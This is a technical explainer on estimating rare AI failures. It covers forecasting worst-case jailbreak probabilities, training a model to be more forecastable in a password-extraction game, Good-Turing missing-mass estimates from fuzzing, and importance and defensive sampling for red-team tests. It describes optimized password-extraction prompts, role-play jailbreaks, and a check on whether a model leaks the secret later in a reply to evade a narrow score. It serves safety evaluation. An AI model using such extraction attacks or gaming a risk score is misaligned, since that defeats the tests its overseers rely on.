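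The researchers then built a task in which the tests would usually lack the most dangerous inputs. In this password game, a model receives a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it, and each prompt tries to extract the word. Each password had 935 prompts. Three of them (0.32%) ended in strings that an algorithm had optimized to make the model leak the word, and the rest were milder attempts. The researchers drew 44 prompts as tests and treated the other 891 as deployment. A random draw of 44 has an 87% chance of missing all three optimized prompts. For Qwen3-0.6B, the typical forecast error was about 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly 60.

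### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behavior on common inputs doesn't reveal how it behaves on rare ones, developers could try to change the model so that it does. Schwarzer and Niekum call this forecastability training. At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

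A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. In an early version without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The researchers therefore blocked the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score, and penalized changes to the model's other behavior.

With these safeguards, training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't trained on. The typical error fell from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterward without changing the model, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

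This result is of limited use because both kinds of training also reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so developers would hardly need an accurate forecast. A gentler version of the method, which keeps the model close to its original state, is a better test. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 (about 1.8 in the error itself) on toxic WildChat prompts, where it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. In the researchers' first attempts on WildChat, before they developed this version, the models' ordinary replies turned into strings of asterisks, and the researchers don't count those runs as evidence.

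The researchers also tried the method on a simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and a test set of 96 layouts usually included none of these. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to reach the goal, which reduced it by a factor of 15. After the researchers corrected both sets of forecasts for systematic errors, the factor was 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training.

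Training on a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

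The larger limitation is that developers must already have examples of the rare inputs. The training prompts in the password game included optimized attacks, and the training layouts in the grid included traps. The researchers tested new passwords and layouts, but not new kinds of danger.

### Checking the assumptions

Wilks's formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but with 59 tests it reaches only the one-in-20 level. A line through ten scores from 1,000 tests can give an estimate for the one-in-a-billion level because testers assume that the tail stays straight to that level and that the tests include the kinds of input that will score highest in use.

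Testers can check whether the tail is straight, but only as far as the highest score in their data. A team with 10,000 scored queries can use 100 of them to forecast the highest score among the other 9,900, then repeat this with many random splits to see how large the errors are and in which direction. The team can also fit the line to the top 20 or 50 scores instead of the top ten. Using more scores reduces rank noise, so if the forecast keeps drifting up or down as the team adds scores, the tail is probably curved. The team can also compare the forecast with one from a generalized Pareto fit, which allows for curved tails.

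They also can't reveal a kind of input that is missing from all 10,000 queries. In that case, the forecasts may match the held-out scores very well on every split and still be far too low for a billion uses.

Even when test inputs closely resemble real ones, the worst failures in real use can be much more severe than tests suggest. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes. For example, suppose severity in tests follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so one case in a billion exceeds 20.7. If real use is the same except that two cases in a billion have a severity above 120, the severity exceeded by one case in a billion rises from 20.7 to more than 120. But two common measures of the difference between the distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, are both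 below one millionth.

A linking assumption would help here too. If every high level of severity is at most c times as common in use as in tests, testers can forecast for cN uses instead of N. With c = 10, the team in the earlier example would forecast for ten billion queries instead of one billion, and its forecast of the highest probability would rise from 45% to 58%. But the team would have to justify c with evidence from outside the tests.

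Jones and colleagues suggest that developers check the forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability as use grows. If a query in the first million uses scores far above the forecast, the forecast for a billion uses is probably too low. Developers may learn this before the model gives a harmful reply, because the highest probability can rise from one in a million to one in a hundred while every reply that users see is still harmless.

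## How many failure modes remain unseen

A system can fail in several unrelated ways. A chat model might leak private data in one kind of conversation, explain how to make a poison in another and encourage self-harm in a third. A test run that finds one of these failure modes may still miss the others, including the worst.

### Missing at least one mode

Suppose a system has K failure modes, and mode i occurs with probability pᵢ. The chance that n tests miss mode i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the chance that they miss at least one mode can't exceed the sum of these separate chances:

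chance of missing at least one mode ≤ Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

This is the union bound. It holds however the modes are related, but it is somewhat high because it double-counts any run that misses two modes.

If ten failure modes each occur in 0.1% of uses, a team that runs 3,000 tests will see about 30 failures and has only a 5% chance of missing any given mode. But its chance of missing at least one of the ten is about 40% (the union bound is 50%). The correction for checking ten capabilities at once also applies here. Allowing a 0.5% chance of missing each mode lowers the chance of missing at least one to about 5%, and takes about 5,300 tests.

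If each of K failure modes has a probability of at least p, about ln(K/d)/p tests keep the chance of missing at least one of them to d. With d at 5%, a hundred modes at 0.1% need 7,600 tests and a thousand need 9,900, so adding modes increases the number of tests only modestly. A single rarer mode increases it far more. If one of ten modes occurs only once in 100,000 uses and the others each occur at 0.1%, 5,300 tests will miss the rare mode 95% of the time, although they will typically produce almost 50 failures from the other nine.

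### Estimating the probability of unseen modes

Testers rarely know how many modes there are or how rare the rarest is. They can still estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of outcome that have not yet appeared. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the standard estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in n tests.

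This works because any test can be treated as if it had been run after all the others. Its outcome would then have been new only if no other test had the same kind of outcome. This is true of a fraction f₁/n of the tests, so f₁/n is a natural estimate of the chance that the next test will produce a new kind of outcome.

A failure mode with probability p appears exactly once in n tests with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the mode's probability times the chance that n − 1 tests all miss it. Summing this over all modes gives the average missing mass (the total probability of the unseen modes) after n − 1 tests.

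Suppose a team checks 10,000 replies and finds 40 failures, which it sorts into 14 modes. Five modes appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other six account for the remaining 29 failures. The estimated missing mass is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The observed failure rate is 0.4%, so about one in eight failures in real use would be of a kind the team has never seen.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, work out how accurate the estimate is. Its average error is at most 1/n. When failures are rare, their formula for the mean squared error gives a typical error of about

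√(f₁ + 2f₂) / n,

where f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. For the team above, that is 0.033%, two thirds of the estimate itself. For the least favorable distribution, the typical error is about 0.79/√n, or 0.79 percentage points after 10,000 tests. Rajaraman and colleagues also quote an older bound that holds with any chosen probability. At 95% and 10,000 tests, it guarantees only that the estimate is within 79 percentage points of the truth, which is useless here.

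The estimate also depends on how testers group failures. If the team counted each differently worded harmful reply as a separate mode, all 40 would be singletons and the estimate would rise to 0.4%. Grouping them all into one mode called "harmful" would make the estimate zero.

### After a clean run

When no test fails, no failure mode has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, like the observed failure rate. But every failure mode is still unseen, so the true missing mass is the whole failure rate p. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on p after 10,000 clean tests is 0.03%.

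The estimate is also zero if the tests found failures but every observed mode appeared at least twice. Testers can then use the Clopper-Pearson bound on the total failure rate, since the unseen modes can't be more common than all the modes combined.

Some researchers avoid an estimate of zero by counting one singleton when they saw none, which gives 1/n. This is convenient, but 1/n is a poor safety bound because a system that fails at that rate has a 37% chance of passing all n tests.

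### Fuzzing as species discovery

Software engineers have used these estimates most in fuzzing, where one program generates millions of inputs for another and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzing campaign like a survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input is a captured insect, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the program's code and whether it causes a crash. Because harmless behaviors also count as species, there are usually singletons even when nothing has crashed.

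The fuzzer AFL tested the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

A crash that nobody has seen is one kind of unseen behavior, so Böhme uses the missing mass as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a crash. This bound is loose. After 124.8 million inputs without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.024 crashes per million inputs, which is about 30 times lower and rests on the same assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution. The species count is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to reveal anything new.

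An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum of about f₁²/(2f₂) unseen species. In the chat example, this is 25/6, or about four more failure modes. For libjpeg-turbo, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths based on the first 12 hours and 5,200 based on the first 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

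Böhme then ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. Estimates of the chance of a new discovery differed by a factor of about 1,000 between programs, but by no more than a factor of 10 between campaigns on the same program. After 100 hours on the XML library libxml2, the fuzzer had found an average of about 7,700 paths, and an estimated third of all paths were still unseen. Another 700 hours raised the average to about 10,800.

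Böhme cites a proof by Orlitsky and colleagues that testers can extrapolate the number of species from n tests only to a sample about ln n times as large. With 10,000 tests, they can extrapolate to roughly 92,000 uses, far short of a billion.

### When the sampler learns from its discoveries

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each kind of outcome keeps the same probability throughout the tests. AFL breaks this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, AFL saves it and generates variations on it, which makes nearby behaviors more likely than before.

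The effect is largest early in a campaign. After one minute, the estimated total number of paths was about seven times too high for one program and 90% too low for another, compared with the estimates at 100 hours. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, discoveries seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 paths until AFL reached a large new part of the program shortly before the six-hour mark. Böhme argues that the problem fades because AFL saves fewer new inputs as discoveries slow down. The error in the estimated total fell to within 10% in the first 12 hours for four of the six programs and by 48 hours for the other two.

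Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) proposed estimators for adaptive fuzzers in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. The ordinary estimate tends to be too low for these fuzzers, because much of the data predates the latest discoveries, which made new behaviors easier to reach. One replacement counts only the singletons that have appeared since AFL last saved an input. Another makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often AFL chooses each input. If n variations of a saved input have produced no singletons, this method uses 1/(n + 2) instead of zero. The second method did better in their experiments, while the first sometimes still estimated too low.

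Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found the opposite error in fuzzers that don't adapt. Engineers often count individual blocks of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach hundreds of new blocks. In an invented example, the 100th test enters a new part of a program and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The estimated probability of a discovery is then 1,021/100, or 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their correction counts the tests that contain at least one singleton. There are three such tests in the example, so the estimate is 3%.

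The correction worked well on Freetype2, a font library. For one campaign, the table compares both counts with the number of tests that found something new when the researchers ran the same number of tests again:

| Time | Blocks seen once | Tests with at least one such block | Later tests that found something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

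Across eight programs, the median error was one-fifth that of the ordinary estimate, though there was almost no improvement for the image library libpng.

People who try to provoke bad replies from a language model also adapt. If they discover that role-play gets past the model's safeguards and spend the next week on it, their earlier counts no longer reflect how they are sampling. They could avoid this by fixing their set of attack methods, drawing a new random sample from it, and calculating the estimate from that sample alone.

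### What no estimator can guarantee

John Rushby, a computer scientist, argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behavior is continuous, but that with software they have little reason to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme concedes that anyone can write a program with a branch so improbable that no estimator would predict it. The reply that typical programs don't look like that is an assumption about programs, and a theorem shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

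Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator of the missing mass can make its relative error (the error as a fraction of the true value) reliably small for every distribution, however many tests are run. More exactly, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for any estimator, some distribution makes the relative error exceed ε with probability greater than ε at infinitely many sample sizes.

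The proof starts with a list of kinds, each half as likely as the one before. It then splits each kind into two parts, one with a quarter of that kind's probability and the other with three quarters. Two systems that differ in which part gets the larger share can produce identical test results even though their missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5. An estimator gives the same answer for identical results, so for at least one of the systems it will be off by at least a sixth of the true value.

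The theorem rules out a general guarantee of precision but leaves open useful estimates for particular systems. Its proof uses an ε of only one in 10,000, which Mossel and Ohannessian didn't try to improve, and most safety engineers would accept an estimate that is wrong by a sixth.

A heavy tail restores the guarantee, because rare kinds are then so numerous that the expected number of singletons grows without limit with more tests. For example, if the probability of the x-th most common kind is proportional to 1/x², a hundred times as many tests will produce about ten times as many singletons, and the estimate's relative error shrinks. When each kind is half as likely as the last, the expected number of singletons stays at about 1.4 however large n is, so the estimate keeps jumping between values such as 0, 1/n and 2/n. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore more dependable for a system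 with an endless supply of new failure modes than for one with only a few left.

Testers can also get the guarantee by assuming a specific formula, such as a geometric distribution with one unknown parameter. Mossel and Ohannessian similarly prove that, without assumptions about the tail of the severity distribution, no method can reliably estimate the chance that the next case will be worse than the worst test so far.

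### Frequency without severity

Missing mass weights each mode by how often it occurs. A mode that occurs once in a million uses adds one millionth to the total, whether it produces an insult or working instructions for a nerve agent. If testers discover several common but mild modes, the missing mass can fall by 90% while the most dangerous mode remains unseen.

If the team counts only severe modes as kinds, the estimate will often be zero, because severe modes are often so rare that none appears. The team then has to rely on the rule of three again. The estimate also covers only failures that the testers can recognize. Böhme gives the example of a fuzzer that generates a working attack on a program's access controls but has no check that would identify it as an attack.

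### Choosing between several samplers

Even a rough estimate of missing mass can help a team decide where to test next. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, developed a method for electricity grids, whose operators may have only minutes to find the dangerous faults among more than 100,000 possible ones. The operators have several samplers, each of which tends to find different faults. Before each test, the method gives every sampler a score and uses the one with the highest:

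score = f₁/n + c√(ln t / n).

Here n is the number of tests from that sampler, f₁ is the number of dangerous faults that one of those tests found and no other test did, t is the total number of tests, and c is a constant the operators choose. The second term is a bonus for samplers with few tests, whose estimates are less certain.

Suppose a team testing a chat model has run 1,000 human-written prompts, with four failure modes seen exactly once, and 100 prompts from an automated attacker, which found no failures. If c is 0.05, the human-written prompts score 0.8% and the automated ones 1.3%, so the team should try the automated attacker again. If the attacker still finds nothing, its score will fall below that of the human-written prompts after about 165 more tests.

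Bubeck and colleagues prove that, as the number of possible faults grows, their method finds dangerous ones as fast as someone who knew how many each sampler had left to find. The proof assumes that the samplers find entirely different dangerous faults and that each draws uniformly from a list of the same length. In simulations, the method also did well without these assumptions. Their error bound for the estimate grows with the probability of the most common outcome, so it is no help when most tests pass.

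The method adapts its choice of sampler but leaves each sampler's distribution unchanged, so it avoids AFL's problem. Its scores show which sampler is likely to find new modes fastest, but not how often users will encounter those modes.

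## Samplers biased toward severe cases

Testers often have some idea where severe failures are likely. A chat model is more likely to do serious harm in a conversation about poisons than in one about recipes, and a simulated car is more likely to hit someone where parked vans hide the sidewalk. A team can draw more of its tests from such situations than the use distribution P would supply. This makes failures there much easier to catch, at the expense of making other failures harder to catch. The share of tests that fail also no longer estimates the failure rate in use.

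### The miss formula with a hit rate

When tests come from a biased sampler Q, the hit rate q replaces the failure rate p in the miss formula:

miss probability = (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nq).

A biased sampler lowers the probability of missing a failure mode if its hit rate for that mode, q, is greater than the original sampler's hit rate, p, and raises it if q is less than p. Because hit rates differ between failure modes, the same sampler can make some failures less likely to be missed and others more likely.

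Suppose a chat model has two failure modes, A and B, which each occur in one message in 10,000, and a team can run 5,000 tests. The team has flagged the conversations that look dangerous, either by hand or with a learned model, and these make up 0.5% of use. Mode A occurs only in the flagged conversations, where the model fails 2% of the time (0.5% × 2% = 0.01%). The flagged set contains no cases of mode B, which occurs in conversations that look harmless. Plain sampling misses each mode with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 61%.

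Now suppose the team draws 10% of its tests from the marked region and 90% from ordinary use. The 10% is the targeted share, a. The hit rates become:

- Mode A: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.209%
- Mode B: 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.009%

The chance of missing A falls from 61% to about 0.003%, while the chance of missing B rises only to 64%. With a targeted share of 90%, the team is almost certain to catch A but has a 95% chance of missing B. With a share of 100%, it would never find B, however many tests it ran.

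Real failure modes may lie partly inside the region. Let m be the region's share of use, and let g be the share of a mode's failures that fall inside it. A test drawn from the region hits that mode with probability pg/m, so

q = p × (1 − a + ag/m).

The hit rate is higher than p whenever g is greater than m, so even a poor marking can help. If the region covers 0.5% of use and contains only 5% of a mode's failures, a targeted test is ten times as likely to hit that mode as a plain one. Targeting lowers the hit rate only when a mode is rarer inside the region than outside it.

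The targeted share can often be small. The team needs only 149 tests from the marked region, 3% of its budget, for a 95% chance of catching A. It might want a larger share if A is much more harmful than B. Suppose missing A is h times as bad as missing B, and the team wants to minimize the expected harm from what it misses. In this example, the best share is about

a = ln(199h) / 100,

which is 5% if the modes are equally bad and 12% if A is a thousand times worse. The share grows slowly because each extra percentage point divides the chance of missing A by about 2.7. But the formula relies on the 2% failure rate inside the region, and a team that has overestimated this rate will choose too small a share.

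### A guarantee that survives a bad marking

A defensive mixture is a sampler that always takes some of its draws from P. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommended it as protection against a badly chosen sampler. An earlier textbook had concluded that biased sampling in many dimensions was risky because testers had no practical protection of this kind.

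Let R be the distribution that supplies the targeted tests. The full sampler is then Q = aR + (1 − a)P, and its hit rate is

q = a × R(F) + (1 − a) × p.

R(F) can't be negative, so q is at least (1 − a)p, and

miss probability ≤ (1 − (1 − a)p)ⁿ.

This is almost exactly the miss probability of a plain run of (1 − a)n tests. In the worst case, the team does as well as if it had run only the untargeted tests. The guarantee holds for every failure set and every choice of R, even a useless one, because the derivation does not depend on how good the marking is.

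With a targeted share of 10%, the team can lose at most the value of 500 tests. To make up for the maximum loss, it would have to multiply its budget by 1/(1 − a), where a is the targeted share. A 95% chance of catching mode B takes 29,956 tests with plain sampling, about 33,300 with a targeted share of 10% and about 300,000 with a share of 90%.

The team can choose the source of each test at random or run exactly 500 targeted and 4,500 untargeted tests. The fixed split never has a higher miss probability than the random choice, though the difference is tiny here. The team can also change its targeted sampler partway through without weakening the guarantee, as long as it keeps a fixed number of untargeted tests. But the untargeted tests must be drawn from P. If the team removes odd-looking conversations from its log before sampling, it has no protection against failures in those conversations.

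### What a clean run of targeted tests shows

With a defensive mixture, the linking assumption holds by design, because no case can be more than 1/(1 − a) times as likely in use as in the tests. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3 / ((1 − a)n).

This is the ordinary bound divided by 1 − a, so it is always weaker than the bound from the same number of plain tests. The targeted tests make the team more likely to find a failure, but targeted tests that find none don't lower the bound on the total failure rate.

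Biased samplers lower the bound on failures inside the marked region. A failure there is 1 − a + a/m times as likely to turn up as under plain sampling, or about 21 times when a is 10%. The table gives the results for 5,000 tests. Both bounds are percentages of all use and assume that the tests find no failures.

| Targeted share | Chance of missing A | Chance of missing B | Bound on all failures | Bound on failures in the marked region |
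|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 64% | 0.067% | 0.0029% |
| 50% | Almost 0% | 78% | 0.12% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | Almost 0% | 95% | 0.60% | 0.0003% |

If a team knew that the region contained at least a share g of all failures, it could claim an overall bound of 3/n divided by 1 − a + ag/m. If g is at least one half and the targeted share is 10%, this comes to 0.0055%, eleven times lower than the plain bound. But a clean run does not show where the failures are, so the team would need other evidence for g, such as where an earlier version failed.

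*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies the same reasoning to systems that face several classes of event. The paper concerns software that shuts down nuclear reactors, such as the software that engineers at the Sizewell B power station in Britain tested with 5,000 simulated emergencies. When there are several classes, the factor c in the linking assumption is the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the tests, so the most undertested class determines the bound for the whole system.

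Biased sampling can also protect a team that is unsure of P. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes of event, with only six tests of the rarest class. The 95% bound is 0.1% if the classes occur in use as often as in the tests. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of that class keeps the bound to about 0.22%, even if the share of any one class is ten percentage points higher than expected. Adding 300 tests to every class, which increases the budget by half, keeps it at 0.1%.

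### Importance weights

When a biased run does find failures, the team has to correct for having looked in dangerous places. It gives each case an importance weight,

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

and estimates the failure rate by adding the weights of the failing cases and dividing by n. Physicists used this method, importance sampling, to study nuclear shielding as early as 1950.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated runs is the true failure rate p. The sampler draws a failing case x with probability Q(x), and the case then contributes P(x)/Q(x). The product of the two is P(x), and summing it over all failing cases gives p. This holds only if Q(x) is above zero for every failing case that can occur in use.

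With a targeted share of 10%, a case in the marked region has a weight of 1/20.9, or 0.048, and a case outside it has a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11. The team expects 10.45 failures from mode A and 0.45 from mode B, and the expected total weight for each mode is 0.5. Dividing each total by 5,000 gives one in 10,000, the true rate of each mode.

Testers usually can't calculate the probability that a user will type a particular prompt, but they don't need to here, because P cancels out of the ratio and leaves only a, m and whether the case is in the marked region. They do need a log of real conversations to draw from, and they would have to screen about 100,000 conversations to collect 500 marked ones. If people or another model write the targeted prompts instead, the team generally can't calculate the weights, although its guarantee against a miss still holds. A team can bias the replies instead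 of the prompts by drawing them from a less safe variant of the model.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single run. A typical run with a 10% share finds about ten failures from A and none from B, which gives an estimate of 0.0096%, about half the true total of 0.02%. A single failure from B would add 0.022%. The variance of one test's contribution is

variance = p × (average weight of failures in use) − p²,

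and dividing it by n gives the variance of the estimate. The table compares the standard errors for 5,000 tests:

| Targeted share | Weight of an A failure | Weight of a B failure | Standard error, relative to the true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.048 | 1.11 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.010 | 2 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.0056 | 10 | 224% |

Targeting improves the estimate only slightly because half of the failures are outside the region. If the region contained every failing case and nothing else, the variance would be about p²(1 − a)/a. A team with a targeted share of 10% could estimate p with a standard error of 10% of p from about 900 tests, however small p was. Plain sampling would take 100/p tests, or half a million in this example.

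The defensive share limits the variance when the sampler targets the wrong region. Hesterberg points out that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − a), so the variance can't be much more than 1/(1 − a) times the variance under plain sampling. Keeping a few draws from P also sacrifices little accuracy when the targeted sampler is good. Hesterberg tested this by estimating the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, with 40 draws per experiment. Drawing everything from a normal curve centered on 2.326 reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 36. The factor was 33 when 10% of the draws came from the original distribution, and 19 when half did.

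The same experiments also estimated the variable's overall average, which the shifted sampler was not designed to do. Its mean squared error was more than 600 times that of plain sampling, but making 10% of the draws defensive reduced this to about four times.

Hesterberg generally kept between 10% and 50% of draws from the use distribution, so the targeted share was 50% to 90%. Those shares suit a tester who has a good idea where the failures are and wants to measure how often they occur. They are too high for a tester worried about unknown failure modes, because in the two-mode example they raise the chance of missing B to between 78% and 95%.

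### How many tests a weighted estimate needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, calculated how many tests it takes for a weighted estimate to come close to the true failure rate. Let P_F be the use distribution restricted to failing cases, so that P_F(x) = P(x)/p for each failing case and zero for every other case. The number of tests needed is roughly

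n ≈ exp(D), where D = average of ln(P_F(x) / Q(x)) over failing cases.

The average weights each failing case by how often it occurs in use. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the sampler covers the failures.

Under plain sampling, Q equals P, so the ratio P_F(x)/Q(x) is 1/p for every failing case. D is then ln(1/p), and the formula gives 1/p tests, which is enough to expect one failure on average. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. The estimate is probably close to the truth if a team runs many times 1/p tests. If it runs only a small fraction of 1/p, the tests probably contain no failures, so the estimate is almost certainly far too low.

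The formula is reliable only if the logarithm of the ratio is similar for most failing cases, which is not true in the two-mode example. With a targeted share of 10%, the ratio is 239 for mode A and 5,556 for mode B, and the formula gives about 1,150 tests. With a share of 90%, the ratios are 28 and 50,000, and the formula gives about 1,180 tests, even though this sampler is much worse at finding B. A cautious team should instead plan to run several times as many tests as the larger ratio.

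Importance sampling can estimate very small probabilities with relatively few samples when testers understand the failure in detail. Li and colleagues simulated a wave driven by random forces and estimated the chance that it would exceed a certain height at one point. They first found the most likely way for the wave to do so, then sampled around it, matching the shape of the failure set's boundary. With 10,000 samples, they estimated a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ with a relative standard error of about 0.8%.

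Their method needs a simulator that supplies gradients (how the outcome changes with each input), a smooth boundary and a single most likely route to the event. They note that the last condition is hard to check when there are many inputs, and that importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling if that condition isn't met. People who test a chat model from the outside don't have gradients, and one prompt can't change smoothly into another.

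In the same study, a sampler that reached the event more often did not always give a better estimate. At one noise level, one sampler had about half as many hits as another, but its effective sample size was 1,942, compared with 892 for the other. The sampler with more hits gave a few of them very large weights, and those few dominated the estimate. Comparing hit rates is enough if a team only wants to catch a failure, but measuring p also requires looking at the weights.

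### Underestimates that look precise

A weighted estimate can be badly wrong even when its calculated error is small. Suppose a robot's safety depends on one random disturbance that follows a standard normal distribution in use. The robot fails if the disturbance is above 4 or below −3. The true failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻³, and nearly all of it comes from values below −3.

The team knows only about the failures above 4, so it draws all 5,000 tests from a normal distribution centered on 4. About half of the tests fail. Each failure gets a weight of exp(8 − 4x), which is about 1/3,000 at x = 4 and smaller for higher values. The weighted estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the correct probability of exceeding 4, but the true failure rate is 44 times as high.

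The team would see no sign of a problem in its results. The standard error calculated from the tests is about 3% of the estimate, so the team would report a 95% interval of roughly 3.0 to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. It would also have seen about 2,500 failures, which looks like plenty of data.

The estimate is still unbiased, because the sampler can produce a value below −3. It does so about once in 800 billion tests, and each such case has a weight of at least 485 million. If one appeared among the 5,000 tests, the estimated probability would be more than 97,000. These extremely rare overestimates bring the average over all possible runs up to the true value. The true standard error is about 28,000 times the failure rate, not 3% of the estimate.

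By Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, this sampler needs about 550 billion tests, while plain sampling needs about 720. Plain sampling with 5,000 tests would produce about seven failures on average and have a 0.1% chance of producing none.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is a general problem. In its theorem, a system fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the tests come from a normal distribution centered on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error of the estimate grows exponentially. The relative error testers calculate from their results grows much more slowly, so they can think the estimate is efficient when it is far too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) adds that the underestimate can be especially severe when k is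 below 1, as it is here (k = 0.75), because the region the testers overlooked is then the more probable one.

The same thing can happen when a program designs the sampler. The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws cases, keeps the worst and refits the sampler to them. Arief and colleagues warn that the method may settle on one part of the failure set and leave out another. Their remedy uses a trained classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures.

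A sampler can also be unreliable in a region that the testers know about. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. Li and colleagues give an example in which conditions in use follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the sampler has variance ½, and failures occur above a threshold. The sampler draws extreme values too rarely, so their weights grow without limit and the estimate's variance is infinite. In a separate simulation, they repeatedly fitted a sampler using a version of the cross-entropy method. Most runs had a small calculated error, but a few had a very large one.

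Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the calculated variance is a fundamentally flawed way to check whether an estimate has settled. They prove that, for any tolerance, the check will probably pass within a fixed number of tests, whatever the problem. Some problems need far more tests than that to give an accurate estimate, so the check must sometimes pass too early. Their upper limit on the fixed number is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the proof's importance is mainly theoretical.

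As an alternative, they suggest checking how much of the total weight comes from the heaviest draw, and accepting the estimate if the average share is below a threshold such as 1%. They also give a counterexample in which half of all use consists of one case that the sampler almost never draws. Every weight in a typical run is then the same, so the estimate passes. The two-mode example also passes. With a targeted share of 10%, the heaviest of the 5,000 draws has about 0.02% of the total weight, yet the tests miss mode B 64% of the time.

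Defensive sampling is a more dependable protection. If the robot team draws half of its tests from the real distribution of disturbances, it will see about 3.4 failures below −3 on average, with a 3% chance of seeing none. If it draws 10% of its tests that way, the chance of seeing none is 51%.

### An upper bound from weighted results

The Clopper-Pearson method counts failures, so it doesn't apply when failures have different weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound for weighted results from a defensive mixture. Let Z be a test's weight if it fails and zero if it passes. Let Z̄ be the average of Z over the n tests, V its sample variance, and β the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

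p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − a)).

This is the version that their proof reaches; the displayed statement of the theorem has a misplaced bracket.

The first term is the weighted estimate, the second allows for the variation the team saw, and the third allows for failures the team may not have seen. The third term depends on the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − a), so it is positive even when V is zero. In the robot example, suppose half of the tests are targeted and none of the others happens to find a failure below −3. The estimate is only about 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the third term alone is 0.34% at 95% confidence, well above the true rate of 0.14%. If the team had kept no tests from P, the weights would have no maximum and this bound wouldn't apply.

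The third term makes the bound very loose for small budgets. After 5,000 tests without a failure, 10% of them targeted, the bound is 0.19%, nearly three times the 0.067% from the simpler rule. If the team finds ten failures, all from mode A and all in targeted tests, the weighted bound is 0.21%, while counting only the 4,500 untargeted tests still gives 0.067%. A team with a budget of this size should use the weights for its best estimate and the untargeted tests for its upper bound. It must choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the lower of the two bounds afterward would raise the chance of error.

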